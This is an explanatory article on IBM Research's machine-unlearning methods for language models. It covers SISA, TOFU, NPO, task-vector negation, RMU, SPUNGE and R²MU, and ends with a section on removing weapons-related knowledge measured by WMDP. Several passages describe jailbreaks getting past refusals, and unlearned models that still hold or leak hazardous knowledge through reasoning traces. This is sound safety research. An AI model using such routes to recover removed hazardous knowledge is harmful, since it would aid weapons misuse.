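# IBM Research and machine unlearning for large language models

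## What unlearning means and how IBM came to work on it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data, knowledge or abilities no longer affect what it does. Work on it grew out of privacy law and at first dealt with small classifiers. Since about 2022, researchers have applied it to large language models, which power chatbots and learn to predict text from enormous collections of web pages. IBM Research entered the field early. Its scientists co-wrote an influential survey of unlearning for language models and have since built and tested their own methods.

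Training data scraped from the web contains private details, copyrighted books, toxic posts and instructions for doing harm, and filters catch only some of it. The rest is hard to remove after training, because a neural network does not store a document in any one place. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, starting from the values left by earlier steps. Every update after the model has trained on a document therefore depends implicitly on that document, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning*, and no efficient procedure exists for calculating the document's contribution and subtracting it.

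The sure remedy is to delete the document and train again, but for a language model that means repeating an expensive training run. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, reports that pretraining Meta's Llama2-7b, a small model, took more than 184,000 hours of processor time, while their attempt to make it unlearn the Harry Potter books took about one hour.

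### Exact and approximate unlearning

Retraining without the unwanted data is exact unlearning, the standard for judging methods that need less computation. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so the same data can yield many different models. *FairSISA* (Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues, 2023), a paper from IBM Research, therefore defines unlearning as exact when the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained on the remaining data alone. Approximate unlearning only has to bring the two distributions close. Theorists usually measure that closeness with a definition from differential privacy, a framework that bounds how much any single record can change a result.

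Bourtoule and colleagues found a way to keep exactness without retraining everything, called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training. The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote. A deletion request then affects only the model whose shard held the record. The developer also divides each shard into slices and saves the weights before adding each slice to training, so that retraining can resume from the last state saved before the record was added.

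Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues unlearned records 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on one of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times and accuracy (counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model cut that loss to about two points.

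In the IBM paper, Kadhe and colleagues applied SISA to three small language models, BERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT2. They fine-tuned the models to recognise toxic posts in a set of about 20,000 from Twitter and Gab, using one, three, five or seven shards. They left out the slicing because saving a language model's weights for every slice takes too much storage. Accuracy generally fell with more shards. Sharding also had a less expected effect on fairness, which they measured by equalized odds. By this standard, a classifier should have the same rates of correct detections and false alarms for posts that mention religion, for example, as for posts that do not. Sharding changed this measure unpredictably and made it worse in several cases. BERT with three shards was consistently less fair on religion than a single BERT.

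Kadhe and colleagues corrected the models' output without changing the models. One method corrects the result of the vote. Another corrects each model's label before the vote, and this generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. They also devised a third method that doesn't use a vote. For each group of posts and each possible pattern of labels from the *S* models, it chooses a probability of calling the post toxic. Choosing these probabilities is a linear program with 2^(*S*+1) unknowns, or 256 for seven shards, and they proved its solution optimal among fair predictors built from those labels.

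SISA has two larger drawbacks for chatbots. The developer must adopt it before training, so it can't help the owner of a single finished model. It also increases the computation needed for every answer. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) puts the computation for a reply at *n* times the usual amount when *n* models have to produce it. For these reasons, most work on language models has focused on approximate methods.

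### The survey

Two months after FairSISA, one of its IBM authors, Nathalie Baracaldo, co-wrote a much broader paper. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) discusses what unlearning should mean for these models. Three of its fourteen authors have an IBM affiliation: Baracaldo, Kush Varshney, and the first author, Sijia Liu, who is also at Michigan State University. The others come from ByteDance, MIT, Stanford, Michigan State, the University of North Carolina and the University of California, Santa Cruz. Liu and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2024 and last revised it that December, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025. The paper is a review, and its tables include sample answers from models before and after unlearning as illustrations rather than as a new experiment.

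The problem of machine unlearning is how to efficiently and effectively eliminate the influence of specific "unlearning targets", and the capabilities that go with them, while preserving the model's performance on everything else. Liu and colleagues divide this problem into four parts.

The target may be a list of documents or a concept. Eldan and Russinovich wanted their model to stop producing Harry Potter content, whether it had learned that content from the novels, blog posts or the news. Influence erasure concerns how the target's effect is removed. The survey recommends that developers study the data and the parts of the model that produce the unwanted output together, and it treats erasure as incomplete if an attacker can still extract the information. Effectiveness depends on the unlearning scope, the boundary between questions the model should no longer answer and questions it should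 answer as before. That boundary is often unclear, as when a model must lose economics but keep econometrics. Efficiency includes computing time, but also the difficulties that arise when the developer cannot find the documents to be unlearned or has access only to the model's inputs and outputs.

The survey also distinguishes between removing the influence of data and removing a capability. Copyright and privacy call for removing the influence of data. Liu and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's demand that WW International destroy a weight-loss app whose model contained illegally obtained children's health data, and they suggest unlearning as an alternative to destroying whole models. Safety calls for removing a capability, because the concern is whether the model can help someone build a weapon, and it hardly matters which text it learned that from.

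The standard for successful unlearning depends on its purpose. If a novelist wants her book removed from a model, the right comparison, at least in principle, is a model retrained without the book. If the aim is to remove a dangerous skill, the retrained model may be a poor guide, because it can learn the same skill from the remaining documents. Liu and colleagues therefore accept that the forget set, the examples that represent what the model should lose, need not come from the training data, and that unlearning has to generalise from those examples to similar material.

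Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should cover both aims. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) deliberately excludes the unlearning of bad behaviour, on the ground that alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, is a field of its own. The survey instead presents unlearning as a possible tool for alignment, partly because examples of bad output are cheaper to collect than examples of good output. The wider definition makes unlearning more useful, but adopting it means giving up the only standard that has a precise meaning.

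### The objective, term by term

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, restores that standard by using invented data. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all of them. Because the authors do not exist, the models cannot have learned about them in earlier training. An experimenter can fine-tune a second copy of a model without the authors to be forgotten and compare the unlearned model with that copy, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for real retraining. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

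One of the invented authors is Hina Ameen, a writer on geology born in Karachi on 30 June 1975. She will serve to explain the general objective that Liu and colleagues write down:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big]\;+\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

θ stands for the model's weights, which training may change. The forget set *D_f* contains the questions about Ameen. A question *x* might give her birthplace, date of birth and subject, and ask for her full name. The paired answer *y_f* is what the developer wants the model to say after unlearning, which is something other than "Hina Ameen". The loss ℓ is small when the model gives the paired answer a high probability, and 𝔼 denotes the average over the set. Minimising the left-hand term therefore makes the model more likely to give the replacement answer.

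The retain set *D_r* contains examples of what the model should keep, in this case questions about the other invented authors with their correct answers *y*. The number λ, zero or greater, sets how much these examples count. At zero, the objective does nothing to preserve what the model knows about the other authors, and as λ grows, the replacement answers have less influence on the weights. Both terms measure only the model's outputs, so a model can satisfy the objective equally well whether Ameen's name has been removed from its weights or is still there but kept out of its answers.

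The developer still has to choose *y_f*, and every choice has a price.

A refusal such as "I don't know" is honest and easy to recognise, but a model trained to refuse questions about Ameen may start refusing questions about other people too. Liu and colleagues warn that frequent refusals make a model unpleasant to use. The retain term should stop refusals from spreading, but in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) judge existing safeguards of this kind insufficient when a model is trained to give a set answer.

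Substitute text keeps the model fluent, but it makes the output false. In Ameen's case, the substitute would be another name. Eldan and Russinovich replaced the novels' distinctive vocabulary with invented generic terms, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". When asked who Harry Potter is, their unlearned model generated a description of a British actor, writer and director. A user cannot tell this answer from an ordinary hallucination.

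The developer can also specify no replacement and only lower the probability of the true answer. Several widely used methods work this way, including NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), which the survey uses for most of its sample answers. In one sample, the model gives Ameen's name before unlearning. Afterwards it answers that the author's full name "is not mentioned" and adds a stray fragment, "sierpina". Given a similar question about another invented author, the unlearned model makes up the name "John Smith". Two samples are weak evidence, but they fit the more general complaint of Yuan and colleagues that unlearning without a target answer leads to unpredictable behaviour and may produce hallucinations.

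Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods on TOFU. Three lower the probability of the true answer, and the fourth trains the model to say it does not know. The forget sets held 2, 10 or 20 authors. To score forgetting, they compared the probability a model gives to false answers with the probability it gives to a reworded true one, then tested statistically whether the unlearned model differed from the copy never trained on the forgotten authors. None of the methods did well. With two authors to forget, the difference was still easy to detect. With more, the models that passed the test had become unusable, and some produced gibberish after only two rounds of training on the forget set.

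The damage was also greater on topics closer to the unlearned material. When Llama-2-7B unlearned ten authors by a method that did include a retain term, its answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors somewhat less so, and its general knowledge hardly changed. Evidently the weights that produce an answer about Ameen also help to produce answers about the other invented authors. TOFU is easier than practical unlearning in one respect, because it supplies the exact forget and retain sets, which a developer would otherwise have to find.

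### What IBM wants from it

IBM presents unlearning mostly as a way to maintain its models. Announcing the work to users of IBM's AI platform in *Why we're teaching LLMs to forget things* (2024), Varshney mentions the personal, copyrighted or toxic information that a model may have picked up in training. IBM's *Teaching large language models to "forget" unwanted content* adds a commercial reason, that retraining takes months and costs millions of dollars. It also raises a concern particular to open models. Because anyone may download and build on them, a flaw in the base model carries over to the many models and applications derived from it. Unlearning the flaw before release would keep it out of all of them, while unlearning it afterwards helps only those who switch to the corrected version.

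Baracaldo describes unlearning there as a way to "patch" a model when something goes wrong, alongside filtered data and other defences. Sijia Liu makes a similar comparison in the lecture slides *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describing unlearning as surgery for model "bugs" that shallow fixes do not cure.

IBM supports the idea of a patch with one result. Baracaldo's team lowered the toxicity score of a Llama model from 15.4% to 4.8% in 224 seconds, without making it less accurate on its other tasks. The article does not name the toxicity test or the version of Llama, so the result mainly shows how fast the procedure can be. Baracaldo says in the article that unlearning methods are "still in their infancy" and do not yet scale well. Llama is Meta's model, and the article does not mention Granite, IBM's own family of language models.

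## How the survey classifies methods, and a second IBM classification

IBM researchers have co-written two classifications of unlearning methods. Liu and colleagues sort methods by what they change. Model-based methods change the weights or add parts to the network, while input-based methods change or filter only the prompts. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by whether their designers mean to erase knowledge or only to keep it out of the answers. One of its five authors, Charu Aggarwal, works at IBM.

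Most research concerns model-based methods, and gradient ascent is among the simplest of these.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the text in the training set more probable. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. It minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where *p_θ*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the true answer *y* after the question *x*. For the TOFU question about Hina Ameen, *y* is her name, and each step makes the name less probable.

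This loss has no lower limit. Each tenfold cut in the name's probability lowers it by the same amount, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simple classifier, the update to the weights behind the true label is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is that label's probability. In ordinary training, updates therefore shrink as *p* approaches 1. Gradient ascent drives *p* towards 0, so its updates are largest for examples the model has already forgotten.

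The weights keep moving away from their starting point, and because the model uses the same weights for everything else, it loses its other abilities too. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. When they made Llama-2-7B-chat forget two TOFU authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically. Stopping early can prevent the worst of the damage, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

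NPO slows this process down. It derives from direct preference optimisation, which trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answers and used the forget set as the rejected ones. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{b}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{b})\big],\qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

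where *p*₀ is the probability before unlearning and *b* is a positive constant. Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, it cannot fall below zero. By the chain rule, its gradient for one example is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac{2}{b}\log(1+r^{b})=\frac{2r^{b}}{1+r^{b}}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{r}=\frac{2r^{b}}{1+r^{b}}\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last step holds because *p*₀ stays fixed during unlearning. The final term, ∇ log *p_θ*, is the gradient that gradient ascent uses, so for each example NPO pushes the weights in the same direction and changes only the strength of the push. At the start, *r* and the factor are both 1. Once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value (*r* = 0.01), the factor is about 0.02 if *b* = 1, and the example hardly moves the weights. If *b* = 0.1, the factor is still 0.77. As *b* approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

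Zhang and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression with forget examples that overlap very little, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Their evidence for language models is experimental. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tried that both passed the benchmark's statistical test and preserved most of the model's usefulness after forgetting 20 of the 200 authors. With a heavier retain term, it also passed the test after forgetting 100 and 180 authors.

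They were surprised to find that increasing the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then produces fluent biographies with wrong details, much like a model that never trained on those authors.

### Subtracting a task vector

Task-vector negation starts by making the problem worse. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted data and records how far each weight moves. This list of changes is the task vector τ, and the developer subtracts some multiple *s* of it from the original weights θ₀:

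$$\tau=\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta_0-s\,\tau$$

Liu and colleagues mention the technique only in passing, as a method related to gradient ascent that takes less compute. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to prove when it works. Pin-Yu Chen and Sijia Liu of IBM co-wrote the paper.

The proof concerns a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, which sorts inputs into two classes. Each task has its own pattern, and the correct label depends on whether that pattern or its opposite occurs more often in the input. The correlation between the pattern of a task to keep and that of a task to drop is α, a number between −1 and 1.

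If the tasks are unrelated (α = 0), subtracting the unwanted task's vector makes the model fail at that task, and the error on the other task grows at most in proportion to *s*. If the tasks contradict each other (α < 0), subtraction works for a limited range of *s*. If they are aligned (α > 0), the theorem gives no safe amount to subtract. The results also hold for a compressed version of the task vector, which needs less computation.

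The theorem is further from practical unlearning than it may appear, because its starting model has random weights and never learned the unwanted task. The developer adds the vector of the task to keep to this model and subtracts the vector of the task to drop. If the two tasks are unrelated, subtracting nothing already counts as success.

Li and colleagues tested the realistic case on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. They scored how closely the model's text followed each original. Subtracting the whole vector lowered the score by 37% for the first Harry Potter book, 35% for the second and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. As the theory suggests, the score for the closely related book fell almost as much as the score for the target. That may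 suit a publisher who wants a whole series removed, but not a developer who has to keep related material.

### Choosing which weights to change

Localisation methods look for the weights that matter most to the unwanted knowledge and change only those. In the survey, Liu and colleagues favour this approach because it could save computation, protect other abilities and show where in the model unlearning takes place. Several of these researchers, including Baracaldo and Sijia Liu of IBM, then helped develop such a method.

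Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, give every weight a score. The score estimates how much the forget loss would change if someone altered weight *i* slightly and the other weights then readjusted to keep the retain loss as low as possible. After several approximations it comes to

$$S_i\;\propto\;\theta_i f_i-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,g_i f_i$$

where θ_*i* is the weight's current value, and *f_i* and *g_i* are the slopes of the forget loss and the retain loss with respect to it. The first term is the weight's direct effect on forgetting, and the second corrects for the readjustment. The constant γ stands for the curvature of the retain loss, which Jia and colleagues assume to be the same for all weights. They set it by hand, at 10⁻⁶ for TOFU and 10⁶ for a test on toxic output, so the correction counts a trillion times more in one task than in the other.

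WAGLE freezes the weights whose scores are closest to zero and runs an existing method, such as NPO, on the rest. It works best with about 80% to 95% of the weights selected, so the result is not very local. In a Llama-2 model trained on TOFU, it favoured the feed-forward layers and the parts of attention that pass on content over the weights that determine which words attend to which.

The largest gains were in how much other knowledge the model kept. One test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, cyber and chemical weapons. NPO applied to all the weights of the model Zephyr-7B raised the average error rate on the biological and cyber questions from 46% to 69%, but it also cut the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 58% to 38%. With WAGLE, the error rate was 70% and the MMLU score was 50%. The scoring is quick, taking about four minutes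 on TOFU, compared with 30 for the unlearning itself.

When Jia and colleagues ran NPO on randomly chosen weights in a TOFU test, the model forgot nearly as well as with WAGLE (0.955 against 0.960, where 1 is best) but was much less useful afterwards (0.42 against 0.62). This suggests that using the scores to choose weights mainly helps keep the model useful and has little effect on forgetting. The result bears on a wider dispute about whether it matters which parts of a model are changed, as Ren and colleagues cite experiments in which changing randomly selected regions worked just as well as localised unlearning.

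IBM Research suggests applying the method to models that write code, which may have picked up personal data or malware in training.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's weights would differ if certain examples had counted for nothing in training. They aim directly at the retrained model that defines exact unlearning, and try to reach it in a single step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}\approx\theta_0+H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f(\theta_0)$$

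Here ℓ_*f* is the training loss on the forget set, and the matrix *H* holds the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe its curvature. Developers seldom use this formula on language models, for two reasons. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with seven billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to invert. Estimates of *H* that take less computation lose accuracy, and the formula is already an approximation.

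Liu and colleagues nevertheless think influence functions are underrated. They cite *SOUL* (2024), in which Jia, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the formula has the same form as a step of Newton's method, a standard way to find a minimum using curvature. SOUL takes many small steps instead of one large one, which should reduce the error, and estimates only the diagonal of *H*. It gave consistently better results than optimisers that ignore curvature. Jinghan Jia and Sijia Liu co-wrote both *SOUL* and the survey. Liu and colleagues also conjecture that restricting the calculation to weights identified by localisation would reduce the error further.

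### Changing only the input

Input-based methods suit developers who can access a model only through its inputs and outputs. In-context unlearning, for instance, puts examples from the forget set into the prompt with wrong labels, alongside other examples with correct labels. Some methods instead instruct the model to avoid a subject, and others use a second model to catch questions about it.

Liu and colleagues argue that these methods may not produce a truly unlearned model and may give weaker results. They compare the methods to defences for image classifiers that hid the information attackers relied on without making the classifier more robust. Those defences gave a false sense of security until someone devised a better attack. The researchers argue that prompts and filters are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a model's safeguards.

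They also cite contrary evidence from a 2024 paper on embedding-corrupted prompts, which found that prompting and filtering can match fine-tuning. In this method, a classifier detects questions about the forgotten subject, and the system distorts their numerical form before the model processes them.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Benchmarks such as TOFU mostly score a model's output, which a filter can change as effectively as fine-tuning can, so a good score does not show what remains in the weights. The argument from jailbreaks is also inconclusive, because the survey reports that jailbreaks recover knowledge even from models whose weights have changed. A better argument for changing the weights is that anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the prompt or the filter, though this argument holds only if changing the weights erases the knowledge.

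### Removal and suppression

Ren and colleagues build their classification on this question. Removal-intended methods aim to eliminate the model's internal knowledge of the forget set. Suppression-intended methods allow for the possibility that the knowledge remains and aim to keep it out of the model's output. They point out that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

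| Method | What it changes (Liu and colleagues) | What it aims at (Ren and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and NPO | Model | Removal |
| Task-vector negation | Model | Removal |
| Second-order methods based on influence functions | Model | Removal |
| Training on refusals or false answers | Model | Suppression |
| Localisation | Model | Suppression |
| RMU, which pushes internal activations on unwanted text towards a random vector | Model | Suppression |
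| Prompts and input filters | Input | Suppression |

Both schemes separate prompts and filters from gradient ascent, but they differ in how they group the methods that change weights. The survey treats training on replacement answers as a variant of gradient ascent, whereas Ren and colleagues put it in the opposite category because it teaches the model what to say instead. WAGLE fits their scheme badly. It would count as suppression because it is a localisation method, but it may minimise the loss used by NPO, which they count as removal.

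A larger difficulty is that removal-intended methods may not remove anything. No theory guarantees that they do, and the supposedly lost knowledge can return under adversarial prompts or further training. Ren and colleagues offer an explanation based on the model's internal activations. If gradient ascent had removed the model's knowledge of Hina Ameen, a question about her should produce activations like those for an invented author the model had never encountered. In a TOFU experiment they describe, the activations for retained and never-seen authors still lay close together after unlearning, but those for forgotten authors formed a separate cluster far away, so the model could still tell the forgotten authors apart from the rest. When the experimenters put a question about a forgotten author in the same prompt as an ordinary question, the model also became worse at answering the ordinary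 one.

Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent teaches the model to treat the forgotten material as a signal to give bad answers. This is enough to satisfy the loss, which rewards errors only when the forgotten question is in the prompt. The same reasoning applies to NPO, which follows the same gradient at a different strength. Their two categories therefore group methods by what they are meant to do, so a method's category cannot show what it has achieved.

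Other surveys divide the field differently. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, group methods by whether the developer changes the data and training objective, the architecture or the weights, with further groups for hybrids and the remainder. They place gradient ascent and NPO in the first group and task vectors in the third. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, extend the subject beyond the model to search indexes, caches and the memories of AI agents, where a fact can remain after it is gone from the model. They compare studies by what each tried to remove, where that information was stored, what the method changed and what the tests established. They use the evidence from those tests to judge whether a method removes knowledge or only suppresses it.

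## Removing hazardous knowledge to reduce misuse

Developers guard against misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers get past the refusals with jailbreaks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing the hazardous knowledge itself, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals finds nothing useful. IBM researchers have tested this idea on small chat models and, more recently, on models that write out their reasoning.

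### WMDP and RMU

Li and colleagues created WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) as a public test of hazardous knowledge because AI companies kept their own tests private. Since publishing questions about building weapons could help someone build one, its questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is part of or is close to the hazardous kind. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The version IBM used has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four answer options, so random guessing scores 25%.

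The WMDP team also developed RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless activations for hazardous text at one chosen layer, so that the later layers have little to work with. Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, write its forget loss and retain loss as

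$$L_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big],\qquad L_r=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\theta_0}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here *h_θ*(*t*) stands for the activations on token *t* in the model during unlearning, and *h_θ₀*(*t*) for those in the original. *u* is a random unit vector, *c* sets the target's distance from the origin, and |*x*| is the number of tokens in the text. Training minimises *L_f* + λ*L_r*. If the forget loss reached zero, every token of hazardous text would have the same activations, and the later layers could not distinguish them. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were.

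A model can reach low loss at one layer and still have the knowledge in its weights. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that much of RMU's effect comes from noise added to the activations once the model detects a hazardous context. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues, who class RMU as suppression.

### IBM's SPUNGE

RMU normally alternates between batches of biology and cybersecurity text. Kadhe and four colleagues at IBM suspected that unlearning such subjects separately would work better. Their framework, SPUNGE, has three steps and works with any unlearning method.

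The developer first splits the forget set by an attribute, in this case subject. The biology part consists of selected research papers from PubMed, and the cybersecurity part consists of passages from GitHub. The developer then runs RMU on two copies of the original model, using a different part of the forget set for each.

The last step combines the copies using TIES-merging, which discards the smaller weight changes in each copy. Where the copies moved a weight in opposite directions, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. For example, if unlearning biology raised a weight by 0.3 and unlearning cybersecurity lowered it by 0.1, a plain average would raise the weight by only 0.1 and undo much of the biology unlearning, whereas TIES-merging would raise it by 0.3. Like SISA, SPUNGE divides the data, but it ends with a single model,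 so producing answers takes no more compute than before.

Kadhe and colleagues tested SPUNGE on Zephyr-7B, with these scores:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.55% | 43.63% | 58.15% |
| After RMU | 31.26% | 27.62% | 56.48% |
| After SPUNGE with RMU | 27.57% | 26.47% | 55.83% |

SPUNGE's reported gain over RMU on biology is 11.8%, the relative fall from 31.26% to 27.57%. The comparison is clearer when measured from the 25% score expected by chance. The original model scored 38.55 points above chance. RMU reduced that margin to 6.26 points and SPUNGE reduced it to 2.57, removing about 84% and 93% of it respectively. For cybersecurity the figures are 86% and 92%, though the original model scored only 18.63 points above chance. SPUNGE lowered the MMLU score by 2.32 points, far less than the 20-point drop NPO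 caused in the same model in the WAGLE experiments.

The team also used SPUNGE against toxic language, splitting the forget set by which of five groups the text attacked: Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with physical disabilities. It then used a classifier to measure how often each model completed a prompt with toxic text.

| Share of toxic completions | Zephyr-7B | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
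| Before unlearning | 20.48% | 15.95% |
| After RMU | 14.61% | no satisfactory result |
| After SPUNGE with RMU | 9.89% | no satisfactory result |
| After task-vector negation | 5.65% | 4.26% |
| After SPUNGE with task-vector negation | 3.88% | 2.96% |

Average accuracy on ten general benchmarks stayed within one point of the original. The Llama result in IBM's web article comes from a different run.

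Task-vector negation did much better than RMU at reducing toxicity, but in preliminary tests it could not remove hazardous knowledge without damaging the model. Success at reducing toxic output is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous knowledge. All these results are from 2024 and used models with seven billion weights, which are far less capable than today's leading systems.

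### Models that reason in writing

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning also affects the trace. Dennis Wei, Parikshit Ram, Nathalie Baracaldo and Sijia Liu, four of the eight authors, have an IBM affiliation.

RMU reduced the WMDP accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, from 61.82% to 30.71%. However, OpenAI's o3-mini classified 19.71% of the model's reasoning traces as still supplying relevant facts, ruling out wrong options or pointing to the right answer. A person who read those traces could learn information that the final answers no longer revealed. RMU had trained the model on hazardous documents, but not on the reasoning that the model generates about them.

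Two simple remedies barely helped. Starting each reply with an empty reasoning section left the leakage at 18.85%, and penalising words such as "wait", which often link one step to the next, left it at 19.56%.

Wang and colleagues' own method, R²MU, adds two terms to the RMU loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\; L_{\mathrm{RMU}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{unthink}}+\beta\,L_{\mathrm{CoT}}$$

For the first new term, they cut each forget document into segments and prompt the model to reason about each one. The loss then pushes the model's activations on that reasoning towards the random vector, as RMU does with the documents. The second new term protects the model's ability to reason by keeping its activations on worked solutions to mathematics problems close to those of the original model. α and β set the weight of each term.

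R²MU cut the leakage to 1.02% and kept answer accuracy at 30.87%, about the same as after RMU. On a 14-billion-parameter model, leakage was 31.18% after RMU and zero after R²MU. With the protective term, the smaller model averaged 52.63% on three tests of mathematics and science, almost the same as before unlearning (52.74%), but it scored zero on all three without the term. Both methods reduced general knowledge, lowering the smaller model's MMLU score from 53% to about 46%.

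In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) found a serious side effect when they tested R²MU on questions about fictional authors. On 95% to 100% of the questions about authors it was meant to forget, the model's reasoning collapsed, typically into repeated fragments that never led to an answer. Wang and colleagues count a trace as clean if its content is irrelevant, so gibberish would pass their test. Some of the fall from 19.71% to 1.02% may therefore reflect such collapse.

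Maccoby and Wang's alternative does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the model's reasoning sentence by sentence. The system cuts the text off at the first sentence that leaks forgotten information, inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. In their main tests, it produced a coherent refusal every time and added 5.9% to the response time on questions about forgotten information. Like other filters, it works only while the weights stay private. Maccoby and Wang have not tested it on hazardous knowledge.

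### Do lower scores mean less misuse?

A lower WMDP score means less misuse only if the test tracks real danger. Li and colleagues expect a model with a low score to lack the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They do not claim that a high score shows a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

Even the low scores are hard to interpret. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that had lost only the hazardous facts might still use that strategy, so SPUNGE's 27.57% may mean that unlearning also disrupted how the model handles such questions. A low score is a less reliable sign of ignorance in a model trained to process this kind of text badly than in an ordinary model.

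A second condition is that developers can separate hazardous knowledge from useful science. Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both good and harmful ends. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of high-school chemistry, from which one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Deleting only the formulas would leave the chemistry needed to derive them, and deleting that chemistry too would remove far too much useful knowledge. Barez and colleagues add that a model may need some dangerous knowledge to behave safely. For example, a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them.

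Li and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that unlearning cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and they suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. SPUNGE's small loss on MMLU does not show how much useful science it removed, because MMLU covers 57 subjects. If all counted equally, a loss of 33 points in each of four biology subjects would lower the average by only 2.3 points.

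The model must also be unable to recover the knowledge in other ways. Barez and colleagues argue that it may rebuild a lost capability from harmless knowledge, for example by working out a security exploit from basic programming concepts. A forget set can include documents that state a fact, but a capability draws on many pieces of mostly harmless knowledge from different fields.

Looking the knowledge up is even easier. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data after filtering out texts related to biological threats. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when each came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. Cooper and colleagues describe a case where the model adds more, in which the user has a recipe for a toxic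 molecule but needs the model to explain the parts he does not understand.

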